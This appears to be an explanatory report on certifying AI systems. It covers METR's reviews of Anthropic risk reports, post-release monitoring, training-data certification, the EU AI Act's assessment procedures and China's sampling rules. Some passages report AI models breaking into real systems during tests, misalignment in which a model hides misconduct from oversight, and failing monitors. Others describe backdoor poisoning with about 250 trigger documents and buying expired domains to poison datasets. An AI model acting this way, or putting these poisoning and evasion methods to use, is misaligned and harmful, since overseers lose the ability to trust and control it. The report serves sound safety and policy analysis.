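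An assessor who can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers can better judge why it failed or succeeded. METR had access to this reasoning for ten business days when it examined the next version, Mythos 5.1. Even so, METR (2026) based its conclusions mainly on background trends and on material that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. An outside assessment like this adds independent judgement, but the company still does much of the measurement.

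An assessor who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run more tests than one who can only query the model. Several of the attacks in the kidney-cancer study use a model's internal workings to calculate which small changes to an image will most increase its error. Without the weights, a tester must search for such changes by trial and error and may miss a weakness that an attacker with a stolen copy would find. An assessor with the weights can also retrain a copy of the model to check whether it has an ability that it did not show in earlier tests. But researchers cannot yet reliably determine a model's intentions from its weights, so even an assessor with full technical access must still infer a lot.

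Internal records can show what an AI system did outside formal assessments. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in. Staff noticed the omission only while assembling material for METR, an outside organization. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. No test of the finished product would have uncovered the fourth break-in, and Anthropic might not have found it if it had not been preparing material for an outsider.

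An assessor can learn from staff and documents what the company tried, what it left out and how confident its own experts are, but this evidence includes opinion. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether its models could automate research when many of its tests were no longer hard enough for them, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

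Wider access does not always settle the question. METR received a private version of the same part of Anthropic's August report, along with extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points they cannot check.

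### METR's October 2026 review

The August report also covers misalignment, where a model acts in ways its developers did not intend. A misaligned model with extensive access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by distorting the results of safety research. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from this as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

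Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

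A certificate that rested on METR's reasoning would need to lapse with each substantial gain in ability, because limited capability protects only until a more capable model arrives. Anthropic moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in about three months. A certificate based on working safeguards might last longer, since those safeguards might protect against the next model too.

METR also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. A company could report the same reassuring result whether its methods catch most dangerous models or only a few, but the result is much weaker evidence in the second case. In a hypothetical example, an assessor initially sees a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and the company's methods never raise a false alarm. A reassuring result lowers that chance to about 0.6 per cent if the methods catch 95 per cent of dangerous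 models, but the chance stays above 7 per cent if they catch only 30 per cent.

### Combining evidence in a written argument

If no single test is adequate, a developer can combine several kinds of evidence in a written argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its misalignment case from eight claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around its oversight without being noticed. Other claims are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do great harm, that severe unknown misalignment is unlikely, and that the company would probably contain most kinds of harm in time. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

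This format lets a critic challenge a specific claim instead of a general assurance. It also shows how much the claims depend on one another. If the first claim is false, finding no misconduct no longer supports the later ones, because a model that can hide its misconduct would produce the same clean transcripts.

Suppose a company uses three checks, each of which would miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, all three checks will miss it 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the same trick defeats all three, they will all miss it 20 per cent of the time. Assessors of a safety argument should therefore spend more effort looking for shared weaknesses than counting pieces of evidence. At present, such an argument can justify a reasoned opinion, but most people take a certificate to mean more than that.

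### Certifying less

An assessor can also limit the certificate to what the evidence supports. For example, a laboratory can establish that a version gave no prohibited answer to 3,000 requests drawn at random from last month's English-language traffic, and another laboratory can check this. METR's finding about Mythos 5 was broader but still limited to one ability and to projects of a stated length.

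Narrow claims work best for systems with narrow uses. A hospital that knows its patients, scanners and staff can ask for a test under those conditions. A laboratory would need thousands of such claims to cover what people do with a general assistant, and it would still miss uses that nobody has thought of. A narrow claim also does not satisfy a law that requires appropriate robustness, unless someone with authority decides that the claim is sufficient. Sellers also have a reason to shorten the claim to "certified safe" in their advertising.

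### Monitoring after release

Real use produces a very large number of cases that tests do not cover. If a system is used ten million times a day and fails 0.1 per cent of the time, it fails about 10,000 times a day, and a monitor that catches only one failure in a hundred will still detect about 100 of them on the first day. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies.

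The alarms come after the system has started to act, so monitoring suits failures that are frequent and reversible. It can limit the damage from an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong file, particularly if the monitor can block the action. It helps much less with a single irreversible failure. Some harm also leaves no trace in the logs. For example, an unfairly low score for a job applicant looks like any other score until someone compares thousands of them. False alarms also make the correct ones harder to find. If a monitor wrongly flagged one ordinary use in a thousand, those 100 correct alarms would be mixed in with 10,000 mistaken ones.

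Monitors can also fail unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers (automatic filters) it uses against chemical and biological misuse. AISI tracks whether people can still follow what AI agents are doing from their actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. An assessor who relies on monitoring to make up for weak tests must therefore test the monitor too, for example by planting known failures and counting how many it catches, and must repeat this whenever the model changes.

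## Certifying training data

Besides testing and monitoring a system, an assessor can examine the data used to train its model. Data are in one respect easier to certify than behaviour, because a stored dataset stays the same unless someone changes it. But people want data certificates to cover several different properties, and evidence for one is often useless for establishing another.

### Four claims in one certificate

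Suppose the vendor of the CV-screening tool buys 200,000 old job applications from a supermarket chain, with a record of whom the chain hired, and trains a ranking model on them. A certifier could attest to any of four claims about this dataset.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How a dataset could pass this check and fail another |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor obtained the data lawfully | Contracts, licences, consent records | Every applicant agreed, but 90 per cent were men |
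| The data represent the people affected | A comparison with the people who will apply | The mix is right, but nobody asked the applicants |
| The data contain no prohibited material | A search of the contents | The files are clean, but a hacker stole them |
| A model trained on the data will behave well | Tests of the trained model | The model ranks fairly, but learned from stolen files |

An assessor usually cannot tell from the data alone whether it is lawful. In a 2025 copyright case that authors brought against Anthropic, the American judge William Alsup held that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Bought and pirated copies of a novel may contain the same words, so an assessor needs the purchase records. Published licences are not a safe substitute. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre et al., 2023) audited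 more than 1,800 text datasets and reported licence omission rates above 70 per cent and error rates above 50 per cent on popular hosting sites.

Representativeness and lawfulness can conflict. In 2019 IBM released about a million photographs of faces to help face recognition work equally well for different kinds of people. IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people in them, some of whom sued under an Illinois law on biometric privacy.

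A representative dataset can also produce an unfair model. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program scored Black patients as healthier than they were. The paper estimates that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Adding more Black patients to the data would not have removed the bias, because it came from predicting costs instead of health.

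*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A claim about a model's behaviour therefore needs tests of the trained model, whatever a search of the dataset finds.

### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act deals with data mainly in Article 10, which covers high-risk systems. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an archived copy of the law as first adopted, distinguishes three uses of data. Training data set the model's parameters, validation data help developers tune the training, and testing data provide an independent check before sale.

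The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's current wording. Providers must manage their data in a way that suits the system's purpose, addressing where the data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, gaps, and likely biases. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. A careful assessor might have caught the problem with the hospital program by checking those assumptions. The datasets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", with as few errors and gaps as the provider can achieve.

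Article 10 sets no numerical thresholds, and these qualities are assessed against the system's intended purpose. The supermarket's job applications may be good enough for ranking shop workers in the same region but useless for ranking nurses. Providers may also meet the requirements by combining datasets, so a collection with few older applicants could be acceptable alongside another with many. A data seller therefore cannot truthfully advertise a dataset as compliant with Article 10 for every buyer, but it can supply an accurate description for the provider to compare with its own purpose.

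The article does little to address the other claims. It requires providers to consider where their data came from, but data-protection and copyright law determine whether they were allowed to collect it. Deliberate tampering falls under Article 15, which requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

Checking for bias is also difficult because a provider cannot tell whether a dataset under-represents an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. A lack of such information held up the fairness assessment of the emotion-recognition system in Graz. The 2026 amendments moved the permission to use sensitive personal data for this purpose into a new Article 4a. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, providers of high-risk systems may use such data only when it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data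 would not do. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

### Who may look at the datasets

When the Act requires a notified body to assess a system, Annex VII gives that body full access to the training, validation and testing datasets, as far as its task requires and remotely if appropriate. If the data do not meet the requirements, the notified body must explain what was wrong with them in its refusal, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again. This is a much stronger power than reading a summary, but hiring tools do not go through a notified body. Market surveillance authorities have a similar right of access for those tools.

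An assessor's right of access to training data does not help if the provider never had the data. The CV-screening vendor builds on another company's language model. Under the Act, that company only has to tell the vendor the type and origin of its training data and how it selected and cleaned them. The vendor can therefore show an assessor its 200,000 applications, but not the trillions of words used to train the language model.

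### The unfinished European standard

A harmonised standard is supposed to turn "sufficiently representative" into something an assessor can check. The draft, prEN 18284, defines metrics and methods for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, a set of slides by Davenport, the working group's convenor, outlines the June 2025 version. That version covers datasets from planning to retirement, with separate chapters on raw data and on annotations, the labels that people or programs add. It also covers keeping test data independent of training data, since a model that has seen the test data will score too well.

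The draft defers to the cybersecurity standard on poisoned data and to the bias standard on removing bias, so a company that followed only the dataset standard would miss part of the problem. Davenport also asked how anyone could standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary" in the rule on sensitive data, and invited help.

The standard is still not finished. The drafters had sent it to the Commission by 10 July 2026, and Danish Standards expected a public consultation in September (*Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, 2026). On 21 October, European Parliament Research reported that the standard was still in development. The standards bodies had already missed two deadlines, in April and August 2025.

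To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards. If national members approve a draft during the consultation, it skips the final vote, and the drafters defer any comments to the next version. If prEN 18284 follows this procedure, companies may gain a presumption of conformity from a text whose faults reviewers have already pointed out. Meanwhile, companies can use the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality, which Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) lists as published international standards, but it gives them no presumption of conformity.

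### Public summaries for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training, following a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary covers the kinds and approximate amounts of data, the main public datasets, and whether the developer used licensed, scraped, user or synthetic data. For scraped data, developers list the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

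A newspaper could learn from such a summary that a developer had scraped its site heavily. A photographer with a small website probably could not, because the site would fall outside the top 10 per cent. Developers do not have to name individual works, and under the Act's recitals the AI Office should not check the data work by work for copyright compliance. The developer discloses the summary, and nobody certifies it.

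Developers must also give the AI Office a more detailed file if it requests one. According to Osborne Clarke, the file's contents include how the developer obtained and selected the data, how many data points there were, and how the developer checked for unsuitable sources and biases. None of these rules sets a minimum standard that the data must meet. As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research.

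### China's sampling rules

China has chosen to use numerical criteria. In February 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Companies that file a public AI service with the authorities are meant to assess it against this document, either themselves or through an outside body, and submit a report.

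A company that wants to train on posts from a web forum would proceed as follows:

1. It checks the forum before collecting anything. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it must leave the forum alone.
2. It checks again after collecting the posts, and may not train on them if they exceed the same limit.
3. It keeps records of the collection and excludes anything that the owner has said others may not collect. For data from elsewhere it needs the open-source licence, purchase contract or user's authorisation.
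4. It filters all the data with keywords, classifiers and human spot checks.
5. It draws at least 4,000 items at random from the complete training data, and people inspect them. At least 96 per cent must be acceptable.
6. It draws at least 10 per cent of the complete training data and checks that sample with software. At least 98 per cent must be acceptable.

"Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, pornography, sex discrimination, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. For services such as medical information, the pass rates in the last two steps also cover two more risks, inaccurate and unhelpful content. Many of these categories serve political censorship, but the sampling method would work equally well with a different list.

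The document allows a company to report that it does not conform to a provision, explain why, and still conclude overall that it has partially met the requirements. If the company assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legality assessments must sign the report.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it under the title *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The "T" marks it as recommended, although it explicitly supports the filing process.

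| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on bad content per source | 5%, before and after collection | 5%, before and after collection, by random sampling |
| Human inspection | 4,000 items from all the data, 96% acceptable | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video, 96% acceptable |
| Software check | 10% of all the data, 98% acceptable | 10% of each type, 98% acceptable |
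| Proof of origin | Records required | Records required, with sample sizes for checking them |
| Where the pass rates appear | In the requirements | In an appendix "for reference" |

The new standard requires more inspection, because a service trained on text, images, audio and video needs four samples of 4,000 each. But its main text keeps only the 5 per cent limit.

It also checks origin separately from content, because an inspector reading a random page can recognise pornography but usually cannot tell whether the author agreed to the page's use. The appendix suggests drawing at least 1,000 items that the company collected itself and looking for a record of each. The assessor then checks 100 of those items for material that others had forbidden anyone to collect. A single failure makes the result non-compliant. For open-source and purchased data, the assessor checks at least 10 per cent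 of the datasets or transaction records.

Both Chinese documents require separate tests of the finished product, even when its training data is clean. At least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be free of the listed risks. It is uncertain how strictly companies follow these rules. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies replace their models.

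### What a sample of 4,000 can find

A random sample of 4,000 items is large enough to detect common faults. If 5 per cent of a billion documents are faulty, the sample will contain about 200 faulty ones. The chance that it contains none is 0.95 to the power of 4,000, which has 89 zeros after the decimal point. The 96 per cent pass mark, which allows 160 faulty items, also works well for common faults. A dataset with a true fault rate of 5 per cent would pass only about once in 500 attempts, while one with a rate of 3 per cent would almost always pass. The size of the full dataset hardly matters, so the same sample size would work for a million documents or a trillion.

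A sample can miss rare faults. If a share *f* of the documents is faulty, the chance that a sample of 4,000 contains at least one faulty document is 1 − (1 − *f*)⁴⁰⁰⁰.

| Faulty documents in a billion | Expected number in the sample | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million (5%) | 200 | Practically 100% |
| 1 million (0.1%) | 4 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 250 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The last row matters because 250 documents can be enough to corrupt a model. In October 2025 Souly, Rando and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more data. They added documents that began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish, aiming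 to make the models produce nonsense when someone typed the trigger but behave normally otherwise.

About 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the malicious documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training data. These results contradict the common assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

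The behaviour tested in the experiment, producing gibberish, is simple and fairly harmless, and a filter for meaningless text might have found these particular documents. The researchers did not establish whether the number of documents needed stays constant for much larger models or for more dangerous behaviour. An attacker with a subtler aim might need more documents, but could also make them look ordinary.

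A bigger sample solves only part of the problem. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of 250 planted documents, an assessor would have to draw about 12 million of the billion. Reading them at a minute each would take roughly 110 working years, and a reader could still fail to recognise the planted one. China's software check covers 100 million documents and would include about 25 planted ones. But even if the software flagged all 25, they would be only 0.000025 per cent of the sample, and the standard allows 2 per cent. A pass rate is the wrong criterion for a fault that does damage in tiny quantities. For such faults, the assessor has to search all the data for something specific and treat a single confirmed find as a failure.

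### LAION-5B

Outside researchers carried out such a search on LAION-5B, a collection of about 5.85 billion links to web images, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. LAION had run a classifier over the images to estimate how likely each was to be unsafe.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023), of the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes a search of the collection for child sexual abuse material. Thiel used LAION's safety scores to narrow the search, then sent the links to a service that compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, so the researchers did not have to view or store the images. They also searched for pictures similar to the matches, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection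 helped verify the results. Thiel reported 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside parties had confirmed 1,008.

That is roughly one suspected entry in 1.8 million. A random sample of 4,000 would have had about a 0.2 per cent chance of including a suspected entry, so LAION-5B could have passed a 96 per cent threshold for this material with a perfect score. Fingerprints also miss any image that investigators do not already know, and Thiel could not check links that no longer worked.

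LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. Some of those links were already dead. Cleaning the list did not affect models already trained on the old one or the copies people had downloaded. Thiel had recommended that developers stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards. The company Runway took down its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024.

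A list of links is also hard to certify because the images behind the links can change. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that many domains in such lists had expired and were for sale. They calculated that an attacker with 60 dollars could have bought enough of them to control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, an earlier collection, or about 40,000 images. Anyone who downloaded the collection later would have received whatever images the attacker had put at those links, even though the list itself had not changed. A certificate for such data needs to include a fingerprint of every image so that later users can detect substitutions.

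### Fairly Trained's certificate for licensed data

A certificate that covers only permission to use the data avoids most of these problems. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer, launched the non-profit Fairly Trained in January 2024 after resigning from the AI company Stability AI, which regarded training on copyrighted work without permission as fair use. Fairly Trained certifies models whose developers have permission for all the copyrighted work they train on. The data must be supplied for training under a contract with a rights holder, available under an open licence that suits the use, in the public domain worldwide, or owned by the developer. The developer must also check its suppliers' rights and keep records of the data used to train each model.

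Most of the first nine companies that Fairly Trained certified made music software, including Beatoven.AI, Boomy and Endel, but the group also included the image company Bria. In March 2024 Fairly Trained certified its first large language model, KL3M, which the start-up 273 Ventures trained on legal, financial and regulatory documents. Such companies can train on a catalogue or archive whose owners they can identify, whereas a developer that trains on much of the public web would have to trace millions of owners.

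Fairly Trained's criterion is stricter than some courts require. Under Judge Alsup's ruling, a developer could lawfully train on books it had bought, but it would not qualify for the certificate without a licence from their authors. A musician who cares about consent may want this stricter standard. The certificate does not cover bias or safety, so a certified music generator might still produce only songs in English.

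Reviewers rely mainly on the company's own written submission. They can ask for contracts and notice that a supplier seems unlikely to own what it sold, but they will not learn from the submission about an unlicensed dataset that the company left out. Certification does give honest companies a way to show customers their sources. A company that deceives the reviewer risks losing its certificate if a former employee or a lawsuit exposes the deception.

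### Proving which data a model learned from

An assessor who inspects a dataset directly cannot be sure that the developer trained on it. As a simple partial remedy, the developer can deposit a cryptographic hash of the dataset before training. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even a single character of the data. The assessor can later check that the dataset provided for inspection matches the hash. A match does not show that the developer trained on that dataset, or that it used no other data.

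*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check what data a model was trained on. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier can start from one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Repeating all of the training would take as much computation as the original run, so the verifier repeats only selected stretches.

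The verifier can also run a test that takes less computation. A model tends to do slightly better on examples it has just seen than on similar ones it has not reached. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the documents the developer says came just before it, the developer's account is probably false. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested this on language models, including GPT-2, and found that their methods detected the known ways of faking a training record.

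Large substitutions of training data are easier to catch than small ones, because computers running the same training do not produce exactly the same numbers. The verifier has to accept small differences, and a developer can hide small changes among them. A few hundred extra documents might have too little effect to stand out. If the developer put them all into one training step, a verifier who repeated 1 per cent of the steps would have only a 1 per cent chance of repeating that one. The verifier also needs the data, the code and the weights, which companies guard closely. The check confirms only that the developer trained on the data it declared, so a developer that declared a pirated library could still pass.

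Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to hand over secrets, because they let a developer prove mathematically that a computation used the data matching a given hash without revealing the data. The obstacle is the time needed to generate the proofs. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years, and large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

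Without the developer's cooperation, an outsider can only query the model and look for signs that it was trained on a particular text. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that such tests barely beat guessing in most of the settings they tried. Sometimes a model reproduces a long passage word for word, which reveals that the text was in its training data. Otherwise, a novelist who suspects that a developer used a particular book will usually need the developer's records, which may take a court order to obtain.

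## Self-assessment and outside assessment in the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Few systems have to go to a notified body, an outside assessor that can inspect the provider's training data and refuse a certificate until the provider retrains its system. The European Commission's 2020 plan gave outside assessors a much larger role, but the Commission narrowed it, mainly because it doubted that enough competent assessors existed.

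### From the White Paper to the final law

In February 2020 the Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission considered a conformity assessment before sale necessary for high-risk applications. This could include testing, inspection or certification, and checks of the algorithms and datasets used in development. Member states could entrust the work to notified bodies, because independent assessment would increase trust and objectivity. The Commission foresaw that systems that learn in use might need repeated assessments, and that a company whose training data fell short might have to retrain its system in the EU. Jacobs and colleagues add that the Commission wanted to avoid assessing any product twice, so AI inside a lift or a medical device would go through the existing procedure for that product.

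The Commission later reported that more than half of respondents to its public consultation favoured combining self-assessment before sale with enforcement afterwards, and that business associations were especially supportive.

The European Parliament asked for more outside assessment in its October 2020 resolution on the ethics of AI. The resolution, which did not bind the Commission, included a draft law under which national supervisory authorities would assess every high-risk system themselves. Systems that passed would receive a "European certificate of ethical compliance", and developers of lower-risk systems could apply for one voluntarily. The requirements covered safety, bias and privacy, but also social responsibility and environmental sustainability, for which it would have been hard to set a pass mark.

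The Commission's proposal of April 2021 required outside assessment only for AI in products that already needed it and for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The Commission argued that professional certifiers knew product safety, but that a hiring or credit-scoring system poses different risks. It also argued that the field was changing fast and that "expertise for auditing is only now being accumulated". It expected strong enforcement after sale to make up for the lack of outside assessment. Cost seems to have mattered less. The Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a system priced at about €170,000, or roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the price.

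The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor disagreed with the Commission. In a joint opinion of June 2021, they argued that third parties should generally assess high-risk AI before sale. They accepted that data protection law does not require this, but pointed out that nobody yet fully understood the risks of AI. Both sides therefore based their arguments on the immaturity of the field. The Commission's argument is also partly circular, since firms have little reason to train AI assessors while the law requires almost no outside assessment.

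The final law of 2024 keeps the Commission's reasoning and limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Legislators widened the biometric group to include systems that recognise emotions or sort people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity. They also let the Commission extend notified-body assessment to the other sensitive uses without a new law. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work.

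### Which procedure applies to which system

Article 43 of the Act sets the conformity assessment procedure for each high-risk system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and gave the article its current wording.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control (Annex VI) or notified body (Annex VII) | The provider chooses |
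| Biometric systems for which these are missing, or whose provider has not fully applied them | Notified body (Annex VII) | Compulsory |
| Systems for infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice or elections | Internal control (Annex VI) | None |
| AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices | The product's own procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added | Depends on the product law |

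Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt if the standards bodies do not deliver standards or if their standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction, and the notified body then assesses only the restricted part. A system that fits both the last row of the table and another row follows the product's procedure.

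The Graz group's emotion detector is a biometric system. Once the high-risk rules apply, the self-assessment that the group practised would not be enough to sell it if the standards are still missing.

The Act does not class an AI safety component as high-risk if the product containing it needs no outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues object that most of the product laws that decide whether outside assessment is needed are older than the AI Act, and that their drafters did not consider how AI might change a product's risks. The machinery law partly solves this problem by requiring outside assessment when a safety function relies on machine learning that can change its own behaviour. Most of the other product laws have no comparable rule, so AI could make a product more dangerous without moving it into a stricter class.

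### Internal control, step by step

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Finally, it verifies that it designed and developed the system, and is monitoring it, as the documentation describes.

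If the provider is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, registers the system in an EU database and keeps the file for ten years.

Nobody outside the company has to see the file before the sale, and the person who examines it may belong to the team that built the system. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the annex requires only one assessment of the quality management system, without the later surveillance that a notified body carries out.

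The Act relies instead on enforcement after a system reaches the market. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, order corrections and take a system off the market. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers give a provider a reason to assess its system honestly, but only if it thinks an authority is likely to check.

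### What a notified body can demand, refuse and withdraw

The procedure in Annex VII has more steps:

1. The provider applies to one notified body, lists the AI systems that its quality management system covers, and declares that it has not applied to any other body.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system and gives a reasoned decision.
3. It examines the technical documentation of the AI system. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must test the system itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it.
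4. If every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient, the notified body can make a reasoned request for access to the model, including its parameters.
5. It issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions, or refuses and explains why in detail.
6. It audits the quality management system periodically, with access to the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems. It can also test certified systems again.

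Making model access a last resort limits what the assessor is likely to learn. The 2021 proposal would have let a notified body see the source code on a reasoned request, without first exhausting other means. Under the final text, a notified body will probably judge most systems from documents, datasets and outputs, and will rarely run tests that require a model's weights.

The provider must also tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate, whereas the CV-screening vendor decides for itself whether a change to its product needs a new assessment.

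If a certified system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets. Providers can appeal the body's decision. Only public authorities can order a recall. The body must report refusals and withdrawals to the authority that designated it. It must also tell other notified bodies when it refuses or withdraws approval of a quality management system, which makes it harder for a rejected provider to find a more lenient assessor.

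### Why standards matter so much

A provider that follows no harmonised standard relies on its own reading of the Act, and the authorities may disagree with that reading. If the provider follows one, its system is presumed to conform, and an authority that disagrees has to show that the provider misapplied the standard or that the standard falls short of the law. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers.

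For biometric systems and some ordinary products, standards also determine whether anyone outside the company checks the product. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of certain machines whose makers may skip outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. If such a product contains high-risk AI, its maker may use this exemption only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

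The Commission reasons that a detailed standard leaves less to an assessor's judgement, so an outside assessor adds less. This is true for a measurable requirement, such as a pressure limit of 4 kilopascals. But the law grants the same exemption from outside assessment whether the standard is strict or lenient. A weak standard would both make it easier for a system to pass and remove the assessor who might have noticed its flaws. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded in 2021 that the standards bodies would probably do the real rule-making under the Act.

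### Three systems under Article 43

**Face identification at a stadium.** A company sells software that compares the faces of everyone entering a football stadium with a list of banned fans, in a country that permits this. The software is a remote biometric identification system. (Software that only confirms that a season-ticket holder matches the photograph on the ticket is not.)

If the high-risk rules applied today, the company would have to go to a notified body, because the choice of procedure depends on standards for the AI system and none of those is finished. The only finished standard, EN 18286, covers the company's quality management. If the standards for the system are ready when the rules start to apply, the company can apply them all and do the assessment itself.

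If the software wrongly matched one spectator in a thousand, stewards at a game with 50,000 spectators would stop about 50 innocent people. A standard could forbid that error rate or merely require the company to measure and disclose it. Either way, a company that followed the standard could skip assessment by a notified body.

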